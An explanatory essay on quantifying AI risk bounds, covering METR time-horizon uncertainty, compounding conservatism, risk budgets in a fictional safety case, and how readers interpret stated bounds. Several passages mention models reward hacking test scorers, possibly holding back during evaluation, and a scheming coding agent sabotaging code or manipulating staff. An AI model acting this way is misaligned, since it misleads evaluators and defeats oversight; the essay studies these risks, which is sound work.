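The suite had many tasks that were too hard for the models of 2023, and those models' failures showed where the success curve fell. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks. METR's fit gives it an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a very shallow curve. Predicted success falls from 50% at 12 hours to only 37% at 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks. With ten tasks of that length, chance alone would typically shift the observed success rate by about 16 percentage points, so the data can barely distinguish a 37% success rate from 50%.

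If a random redraw of the suite leaves out a few long tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond 30 hours, and there are no longer tasks to pull it back. The lower end is firmer because many successes on shorter tasks prevent the curve from crossing 50% early. METR's published figures for three successive Claude models show the imbalance:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
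|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4h 49m | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12h | 5.3h to 66h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16h | 8.5h to 55h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The interval for Mythos Preview is the narrowest of the three but the least trustworthy. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Redrawing the suite only reuses the tasks METR has, so it can't show how the model would have done on harder ones. A METR researcher, replying to the critique on LessWrong, had already described the true horizon of Opus 4.6 as "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure" with those tasks.

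The remedy is longer tasks, which are hard to make. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR and the research group Epoch AI did build a set of long programming tasks, called MirrorCode, but it proved less representative than the existing suite, and models had partly mastered it before it was finished.

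METR published a new task suite in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour working week is longer than any task in the old suite, so METR could have reached that figure with the old tasks only by extrapolating.

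### Elicitation

METR measures what a model does with particular tools and a particular budget. Like other capability test results, this measurement is a lower bound, because better elicitation turns some failures into successes and seldom does the reverse. More skilled users might therefore get the model to perform above even the upper end of METR's interval.

METR tries to keep this gap small. It first runs a new model on a separate set of practice tasks, where it chooses a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its work, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main suite and checks whether the model had a large enough budget. An evaluator can extend this check by testing at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, the result is clearly a lower bound and may be far too low.

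Another check is to swap the scaffold. A critique on LessWrong originally argued that METR was underestimating models because it didn't run them in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. This claim was later corrected, because METR had tried both and found no significant difference from its own scaffold. That result is useful evidence that METR wasn't missing an easy gain, but it is a weak finding when the error bars span a factor of two or more in each direction, even though they are somewhat smaller for comparisons on the same tasks. It also doesn't show what further training could bring out, or whether a model was holding back.

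A lower bound can be too high as well, if some of the successes aren't genuine. Models sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR searches for such cases with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Any reward hacking they miss raises the estimate.

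### Doubtful human times

The horizon is measured in human hours, so errors in the human times carry over to it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In March 2026, METR compared different people's times on the same tasks to see how noisy they were. It estimated that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

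Random errors in task lengths don't cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite, because the tasks that look longest tend to be those whose lengths were overestimated. A model that completes them gets credit for harder work than it did. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and for leading models METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. When METR instead counted every task over eight hours as eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%.

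Other corrections raise the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

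In the same reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the intervals only 14% wider, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A systematic error is plausible because the testers lacked the background a regular employee would have, and METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert needs. Timing more testers of the same kind would reduce the random error but not the systematic error.

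### The choice of curve

In March 2026, METR corrected the fit by removing a penalty term that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This prompted METR to test the effect of other modelling choices by fitting the data in eleven alternative ways. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by as much as 35% and raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%.

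Failures on the easiest tasks cause much of the problem. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

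METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit. The best predictor was a version of the standard curve with the same steepness for every model, which puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, substantially below 12 hours. A reader who cares about the level should probably prefer this estimate. It is still well inside the published interval, as are the estimates from most of METR's other variations.

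Nguyen and Fithian started from this better version and also relaxed the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The change mattered most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

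For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the version they started from. This is consistent with METR's finding that Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to the choice of curve, because all the curves Nguyen and Fithian compared share one steepness across models, and that feature lowered Opus 4.6's estimate in METR's analysis. The curves also agree only over lengths for which tasks exist. Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again or climb steeply, and no one can tell which from the current data.

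### Why the trend is firmer than the levels

METR's chart is famous mainly for its growth rate, which has held up better than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if the human times are all too high by the same factor, every model's horizon is too high by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same.

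This protection fails when the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger programmers to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and might distort the doubling time. METR would have to release more data for anyone to test this. METR also notes that most of its longer tasks have no measured human time, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could have made progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

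The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Enlarging the suite in January 2026 shortened it by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Someone planning when to prepare new safeguards can rely on the trend more than on any one horizon, but shouldn't expect it to be accurate to within a few weeks.

### The gap between test and use

Unlike much real work, METR's original tasks are self-contained, clearly specified, and can be scored by a program. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge a model's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. The kind of task matters even more. When METR applied its method to visual tasks on a computer, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. An interval calculated from the software tasks alone would not have shown that a gap this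 large was possible.

The November 2026 update includes direct tests of some of this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of benchmark results.

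Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the gap. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam derives from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably overstate the effect of the tests alone, because Naam's figures for recent models are extrapolated from another benchmark index. The ratios therefore include any extrapolation error as well as the difference between tidy and messy work.

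How much the gap should reassure anyone depends on the risk. A company that wants to replace an employee needs the model to handle messy work, but an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model, such as breaking into a system, where success is easy to check. Results on tidy tasks may be a fair guide to how well the model would do at those.

### Using the two ends in a decision

METR's published interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts. A decision-maker has to allow for other sources of error separately, and how much they matter depends on the threshold for action. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 2 hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours. Even if the human times were systematically too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the corrected lower end would be 2.3 hours, so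 the developer should still add the safeguards.

If the limit is 4 hours, the lower end of the interval still looks high enough. But METR's correction for noisy task lengths would lower it to about 3.4 hours if the correction applied in the same proportion, while counting failed human attempts would raise it to about 7 hours. The result is therefore less settled than the printed interval suggests, and better data on how long the tasks take humans would be worth paying for.

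A limit of 100 hours is harder to handle. The upper end for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, but this isn't enough to show that the model is below the limit. The figure is more than twice the length of the longest task, and it depends on the assumption that METR's elicitation brought out everything the model could do. To support a claim that the model is below the limit, the developer would need tasks of around 100 hours that the model usually fails, even when skilled people have done their best to help it succeed.

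## Combining bounds on the parts of a risk

A developer who lacks the resources for 30,000 failure-free test tasks can try splitting the risk into parts that are easier to test. Suppose the agent permanently destroys a customer's records only if four things happen: a task gives it access to live records, it issues a destructive command, an automatic check lets the command through, and the backup fails. If each has a probability of one in ten once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per task. About a hundred trials are enough to roughly measure a probability of one in ten. The developer can also see which of the four figures is least certain. Anthropic divides the risk from misaligned models into factors in a similar way.

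Other risks divide into *pathways*, each of which can cause the harm on its own. For example, the agent might delete records, leak them or pay the wrong supplier. Analysts multiply the probabilities of factors and add those of pathways. Multiplying loosens a bound much more than adding does.

### Multiplying upper limits

Suppose the developer's uncertainty about each of the four factors is *lognormal*, with a median of 0.1 and a 95th percentile of 0.3. This means that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, so the factor is as likely to be below 0.033 as above 0.3. Multiplying the four upper limits of 0.3 gives 0.0081, or 1 in 123, which is 81 times the median risk of 1 in 10,000.

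If the four uncertainties are independent, that figure is far too high, because all four factors are unlikely to be near their upper limits at once. On a logarithmic scale, four independent uncertainties combined have only twice the spread of one (the square root of four). The 95th percentile of the product is therefore 9 times the median (3²), not 81 times (3⁴), and 1 in 123 is the 99.95th percentile. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how multiplying an upper percentile of several independent inputs gives a higher percentile of the result, by an amount that depends on the number of inputs.

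However, the errors may not be independent. If the same team estimated all four factors with test tasks that were too easy, all four estimates are probably too low. The table shows how much this matters.

| Assumption about the four uncertainties | 95% upper limit on the risk | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,100 | 9 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms | 1 in 310 | 32 |
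| Rise and fall together perfectly | 1 in 123 | 81 |
| Two are extreme when the other two are only fairly high | 1 in 53 | 188 |
| No assumption | 1 in 25 | 399 |

The fourth row shows that the product's 95th percentile can be higher than under perfect agreement, which concentrates the most extreme values in a few cases. If different factors are instead extreme in different cases within the worst 5%, the product is high throughout that 5%, and its 95th percentile rises. The last row is a guarantee rather than an estimate, obtained by multiplying the 98.75th percentiles of the four factors, for reasons that also apply to confidence bounds.

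### How often several bounds hold together

With four 95% bounds, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 20%, so the developer can guarantee only 80% confidence that all four hold. If the tests are independent, this rises only to 81.5% (0.95⁴). If all four bounds hold, the true risk can't exceed their product, though the product may still be a poor estimate of it. The risk can also stay below the product when one factor exceeds its bound, if another is low enough to make up for it. The real confidence in the product as a bound is therefore often higher than 80%, but the developer can't claim that without more assumptions.

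To guarantee 95% confidence overall, the developer can calculate each of the four bounds at 98.75% confidence. If a test has no failures, this raises the constant in the rule of three from 3.0 to 4.4. The increase is modest for one bound, but it makes the product of all four more than four times as high.

Adding bounds can also give a looser total than the evidence supports. Suppose the developer runs a separate test of 3,000 tasks for each of four kinds of serious failure and finds no failures. Each test gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000, and the bounds sum to 1 in 250. But if the four rates added up to more than 1 in 1,000, at least one of the independent tests would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time. The results therefore support a 95% bound of 1 in 1,000 on the total, a quarter of the sum. If one set of 3,000 tasks could have revealed all four kinds of failure, finding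 none would support the same bound with a quarter as many tasks. The developer should bound the total directly when it has the data to do so.

When a direct calculation isn't possible, adding upper limits overstates the combined limit much less than multiplying them does. Four independent pathways, each with a median risk of 1 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 3 in 10,000, have upper limits that sum to 12 in 10,000. The 95th percentile of the total risk is about 8.5 in 10,000, so the sum overstates it by a factor of 1.4. Multiplying the upper limits of the four factors overstated the limit on their product by a factor of 9.

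### Methods that assume less

Ferson and Siegrist complain in *Verified computation with probabilities* that analysts routinely assume exact probabilities, independent variables and a perfectly known model, usually for mathematical convenience and not because of evidence. Several methods let analysts drop some of these assumptions.

*Interval arithmetic* needs only the two ends of each range. For positive factors, the analyst multiplies the four lower ends and then the four upper ends. If each of the agent's factors lies between 0.033 and 0.3, the risk lies between 1 in 810,000 and 1 in 123. Like any worst-case bound, this range doesn't show which values inside it are likely. Interval arithmetic also allows every pairing of values. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, call this "nondependence" and distinguish it from independence, a much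 stronger claim about probabilities. An analyst who knows that some pairings can't occur can often narrow the range.

The *Fréchet limits* apply to events whose probabilities are known but whose dependence isn't. If two events have probabilities a and b, then:

- the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b
- the probability that at least one happens is at least the larger of a and b and at most a + b (or 1, if that is smaller).

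*R-BED* applied the upper limit for "both" to two safeguards. The upper limit for "at least one" is why the risks from different pathways can safely be added even when the pathways overlap.

These limits concern dependence between events, whereas the table above concerned dependence between errors in the estimates, and the developer has to deal with both. In the agent's case, each factor is the probability of an event *given that the earlier ones have happened*, so the product of the true values is exactly the probability that all the events happen, however closely they are related. If the developer had instead measured how often the check misses destructive commands in general, the product could be badly wrong, because this agent may issue just the kind of commands that the check misses. With four unconditional probabilities of at most 0.3, the Fréchet upper limit on all four events happening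 is 0.3, which is 37 times the product of the four bounds.

A *probability box* is useful when the analyst knows something about a distribution but cannot specify it exactly. It consists of two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity lies below each value. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) explains how to build them. Suppose the developer is confident that one factor follows a lognormal distribution with a given spread, but knows only that its median is between 0.05 and 0.2. The probability that the factor exceeds 0.3 is then between 0.4% and 27%, and its 95th percentile is between 0.15 and 0.6.

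An analyst can multiply probability boxes with or without assuming independence, and doesn't have to invent a precise distribution. If all four factors have the box just described and are independent, the 95th percentile of the risk lies between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 69. Without the independence assumption, this range is wider. The method gives the same answer as interval arithmetic when the analyst knows only ranges, and the ordinary probabilistic answer when the analyst knows the distributions and their dependence exactly, because the box's two curves then merge.

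### The dispute over stacked caution

In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks from chemicals by combining emissions, human exposure and the cancer risk per unit of exposure. It aimed for a "plausible upper bound" and made cautious assumptions at each step. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) argued that these assumptions compounded, making the final estimates too high to be plausible. Assessors might assume that a factory always ran at full capacity, that someone spent a lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested. Converting doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight alone raised the estimate about 13-fold.

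If a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors set each at twice its expected value, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk. Estimates of the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, varied by a factor of 35,000, depending on which of two options was used for each of three assumptions. Under its standard procedure, the EPA would have chosen the most cautious option for each assumption.

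Nichols and Zeckhauser's strongest point is that being more cautious about some risks than others can increase harm. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who restricts B may drive people to use A. They recommended that regulators use the expected value of the risk instead. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000 and nearly twice the most likely one.

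Adam Finkel, a risk analyst, accepted that uneven caution distorts priorities but thought the critics had confused how unlikely a high estimate is with how much it matters. Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded it, because a few very high readings pulled up the average. When a quantity is this skewed, an estimate that looks cautious may be no higher than the expected value.

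Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, compares the mean of an uncertain estimate with its upper percentiles. If the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median, close to the 90th percentile, which is 19 times the median. At a factor of 25, the mean is about equal to the 95th percentile. With still wider uncertainty, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile, and multiplying several such percentiles understates the expected risk.

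Both sides have the arithmetic right, but which side is right about a particular risk depends on how wide the uncertainties are. In the agent's example, each factor has a standard error of only a factor of two. Each upper limit is 2.4 times the factor's mean, so the product of the four upper limits is 33 times the expected risk, much as Nichols and Zeckhauser feared. Perchloroethylene is closer to Finkel's case. If experts gave even odds on each of the three choices independently, the highest estimate would have a probability of one in eight, so the expected risk would be at least an eighth of that estimate, despite the 35,000-fold range.

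Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposed two ways to measure the effect. The first is the product of the factors' upper percentiles divided by the same percentile of the simulated risk. The second is the percentile of the simulated risk at which that product falls. For the agent's four independent factors, the ratio is 9 and the product falls at the 99.95th percentile. Cullen also applied the measures to five published simulations and found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less notably in others, so an analyst has to check each case.

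Finkel also objected that assessments often left out whole routes of exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, so some of the apparent excess caution made up for omissions. And when researchers analysed the full uncertainty for the solvent methylene chloride, they found that a true 95th-percentile estimate might have been 1.5 times the EPA's original figure, which the agency had just cut by a factor of nine.

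By 1994, Finkel and the critics agreed that assessors should report the range of possible risks and how likely each part of it is, but they still disagreed about what to do when scientists can't choose between models. Finkel wanted the EPA to adopt the most cautious model that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible. *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, a response in the same National Academies volume, favoured the best available science and central estimates, and regarded Finkel's rule as a value judgement. Finkel replied that a central estimate also involves a value judgement, since it treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad.

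The problem also occurs in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, guidance for the British industry, describes excessive caution as relatively common. One symptom is a safety case that lists many shortfalls at a facility when a similar or more hazardous facility has few or none.

### Dividing a risk budget

Analysts can also work in the other direction, starting with a limit on the total risk and giving each pathway a share. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does this for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots which work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. The safety case is meant to show that the probability of unacceptable harm from three months' use is below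 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products.

Half of this budget, 1 in 20,000, goes to harm that involves human malice and half to harm that doesn't. The second half is divided into 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims that conflict with the company's. These figures are targets, and the case includes no derivation of the overall figure. The case supports only a decision to fund more work on the controls, because most of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

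To justify adding the shares, the case assigns each harm scenario to exactly one branch, using the dominant cause when there are several. Barrett and colleagues note that they haven't tested this rule on scenarios with mixed causes. A scenario that belongs to no branch is more dangerous than one counted twice, because the budget leaves it out, whereas double counting only makes the total more cautious. When Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British guidance on human insiders, they found that the case didn't consider an AI that manipulates employees or helps an outsider gain access.

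A scheming agent could cause harm through the robots' code or by acting directly on the company's systems. The case allots the entire scheming budget, 1 in 40,000, to the first pathway and has no figure yet for the second. Unless RobotCorp lowers the first figure, any risk from the second pathway could put the total over the limit.

Within the code pathway, the case relies on several layers of protection, including reviews that catch harmful code and physical limits on what a robot can do. Suppose reviews and physical limits each have a 1 in 200 chance of failing to stop a single sabotage attempt. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 40,000. If their dependence is unknown, that chance could be as high as 1 in 200, the Fréchet upper bound. Showing with 95% confidence that one layer misses at most 1 in 200 faults takes about 600 planted faults without a miss, while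 showing that it misses at most 1 in 40,000 takes about 120,000. Evidence that the layers fail for different reasons could therefore be far more useful than more tests of either layer. The calculation covers only one attempt, but the budget covers three months, in which a scheming agent could try many times.

Barrett and colleagues' case requires that its parts have no failure in common. For code review, they list possible shared failures as an open and serious objection. They call for measuring whether the automated checking tools miss the same faults, because if the tools do, the whole set may catch no more than a single tool would.

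### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Taking the worst case can also loosen a bound when the uncertainty is about which theory of the world is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail starts with a list of theories about how the world works, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as data arrive. Because the true theory is unknown, the guardrail looks for an upper bound on the probability of harm that the true theory predicts.

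The simpler of their two bounds for data that may change over time holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the true theory is on the list:

harm ≤ the largest value of (current probability of a theory × harm it predicts) / (δ × prior probability of the true theory)

If the true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the guardrail has to multiply the product of each theory's probability and predicted harm by 20,000. A theory that now has a probability of 0.1% and predicts a 10% chance of harm then gives an upper bound of 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, the product would have to be below 1 in 2 million for every theory on the list.

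The second bound can't exceed 1, because it is the highest probability of harm that any theory in a chosen set predicts. To choose the set, the guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier theories. The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. With the same figures, α has to be below 1 in 20,000, so even very unlikely theories stay in the set, and any one of them can block an action by predicting disaster.

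Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. At the start of the game, for example, all the theories are equally likely and all remain in the set, including one in which every feature of an action adds to its reward. Under that theory, most of the actions would be more likely than not to cause an explosion. If the guardrail blocks them, the agent can't collect the evidence that would count against the theory.

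With a larger α, the agent could do more, but the guarantee no longer held. When α was close to 1, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from dangerous actions, and deaths were frequent. Bengio and colleagues also tried a guardrail that averaged the predicted harm over all the theories, which amounts to the expected value that Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended. This guardrail prevented deaths when the permitted probability of harm was small, but not when it was larger. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

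More data don't always help, because a pessimistic theory becomes less probable only if it predicts the observations less well than other theories do. If the developer's test left out tasks that involve moving a database, for example, the clean run is no evidence against the theory that the agent deletes records on all of them. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions to the agent. The guardrail could then learn that an action is harmless before the agent tries it.

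## Stating a bound in numbers, words and graphs

A correct bound can still mislead the people who act on it, depending on how its author states it. Psychologists have tested many ways to state a bound, usually with forecasts of weather, floods or climate change. Most participants were students or paid online survey respondents, and none judged the failure rate of an AI system. The results are probably a fair guide to how executives, journalists and customers read a bound, but regulators and engineers may read it differently.

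### One limit or two

The same audience can be described as "more than 100 people" or "less than 200 people". The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) used this example in a lecture on how compatible descriptions can convey different things. Someone who says "more than 100" is probably pleased with the turnout, while someone who says "less than 200" probably isn't.

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, found the same effect with probabilities. In three experiments, people read climate forecasts that gave an event either an "over X%" or an "under Y%" chance. "Over" led them to think of reasons why the event might happen, while "under" more often led them to think of reasons why it might not. For example, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons for it to melt, while those who read "under 50%"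 mostly gave reasons for the melting to slow down. A forecaster who believed the chance was 40% could honestly have written either. Participants also inferred from the choice of limit what the forecaster believed and whether the probability was rising or falling.

*Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) reports three studies in which lower limits were generally more common than upper limits and seemed more appropriate. This is partly because someone who earns $60,000 has also earned $50,000 along the way, but not the reverse. An upper limit therefore sounds like a denial that the amount is large, and people infer more from it about the speaker's concerns.

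This is awkward for safety testing because a test of a failure rate usually produces an upper bound. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, "The agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks" sounds reassuring, while "The test can't rule out a failure rate ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000" sounds like a warning. The warning is more useful because it mentions the limit, but it may also suggest that the tester suspects a rate that high. Giving both ends of the range, "between 0 and 1 in 1,000", favours neither impression as long as the limit appears beside them.

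Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2019), in *The taming of uncertainty*, advise readers to find out whether the speaker chose the limit freely or was answering someone else's question. If a regulator asks whether the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, "yes, below" is a fair reply, but a developer who uses the same words in a press release is choosing to reassure. They add that the choice between an upper and a lower limit can suggest agreement or disagreement. If the developer reported "at most 1 in 1,000" for this agent and "at least 1 in 3,700" for another that failed three times in 3,000 tasks, the two results would sound like opposites, although their ranges overlap.

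A loose lower limit on capability can mislead readers, because they tend to assume the true value is close to it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be as informative as the situation requires. If a climate scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", listeners will expect a figure not far above 1.5, because a scientist who expected 4 degrees would have chosen a higher minimum. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a report that gave only "at least 5.3 hours" would probably lead readers to assume far too low a figure. If the test can't establish an upper limit, the report should say so.

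Leaving out the words "upper bound" may be the worst option. When people read a forecast that some number of people will live or die, they tend to treat the number as a minimum. More numerate people often do this more, so it isn't a sign of carelessness. If people treat failure rates the same way, they will read a bare "1 in 1,000" as "at least 1 in 1,000" when the tester means "at most 1 in 1,000".

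### A range alone or with a best estimate

A range doesn't show which values inside it are more likely, so readers have to guess. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which these guesses varied a great deal. Some people thought every value in the range was equally likely, while others, especially the more numerate, thought the middle values were most likely, roughly as in a bell curve. Adding a best estimate led more people to assume a bell curve, and simple graphs reduced the variation between people. The results were similar for ranges of probabilities and ranges of outcomes, which makes it more plausible that they apply to failure rates.

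A bell curve is roughly right for many forecasts, so a best estimate helps. But a bell curve is wrong after a run with no failures, like the agent's, because a failure rate of zero fits that result best and the fit gets steadily worse as the rate rises. The table shows how much the answer to the developer's question depends on the imagined shape of the curve.

| How a reader pictures the range from 0 to 1 in 1,000 | Implied chance that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
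|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 1 in 2,000 | about 3% |
| Every rate in the range equally likely | 10% |
| Rates near zero likeliest, as the clean run and a flat prior imply | 26% |

The last figure depends on its flat prior, and a prior that favoured low rates would raise it. But a reader who pictures a bell curve has misunderstood the test result, whatever their prior.

It is therefore hard to choose a best estimate to print beside the agent's range. Readers may take zero to mean that the agent never fails. Using the flat-prior average of 1 in 3,000 would require explaining the prior. A figure in the middle of the range would encourage readers to picture a bell curve centred on it. The simplest solution is to give the raw count, "no failures in 3,000 tasks", and add that rates near zero fit this result best. The problem mostly disappears once there are failures to count. For example,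 three failures in 3,000 tasks give an obvious best estimate of 1 in 1,000.

Readers may also interpret a range in the way that suits them. Two studies found that people's motives and worldviews affected the distribution they imagined inside an ambiguous range, even after the researchers controlled for numeracy and general reasoning ability. The effect was weaker when the correct interpretation was clear. A sales manager could easily picture the agent's true failure rate as close to zero while a critic pictured it as close to 1 in 1,000, and both could cite the same line of the report. Adding a sentence about which rates best fit the data would make it harder to interpret the range so differently.

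### Width and the confidence level

A wide range is more likely to contain the true value than a narrow one inside it, but it shows that the forecaster knows less. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, often has to choose between the two. For example, it can call a sea level rise of 26 to 55 cm "likely", or call a much vaguer statement "very likely".

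In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (2019), Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues tested how people understand this trade-off. In five experiments, 923 participants from Britain, Norway and the United States compared forecasts from different teams of scientists. For example, one team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4 degrees and another 2.2 to 5.4 degrees. In the four experiments that offered three possible answers, 45% of answers treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one.

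People's answers depended on how the question was worded. When Løhre and colleagues asked which forecast "conveys more uncertainty", most people chose the wide one. When they asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide range and 25% chose the narrow one. The wide range is the only logical answer to that question because it contains the narrow one. In a sixth experiment, 105 students in Oslo read an explanation of both ways of thinking and found it slightly more intuitive that wide ranges mean uncertainty, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

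Printing the confidence level next to a range seems to help readers judge how certain a forecaster is. In two experiments in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), people compared a geologist who gave a narrow range with one who gave a wide range. Without confidence levels, 88% thought the forecaster with the narrow range was more certain. In a similar scenario where the narrow range had a probability of 50% and the wide one 90%, 87% thought the forecaster with the wide range was more certain.

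The agent's developer should always print a bound with its confidence level. A reader who saw the 90% and 99% bounds without those labels might think that the 99% bound came from a worse agent or a shorter test.

#### What readers infer from "95%"

People also struggle to work out how likely the values in the middle of a range are. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, told 200 students about the annual rainfall in four invented towns. One town had a 95% chance of a yearly total within 12 inches of the average. The others had a 90%, 75% or 60% chance of a total within a correspondingly narrower range, so all four ranges implied the same bell curve. The students then estimated the chance of a total within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, for which the right answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%.

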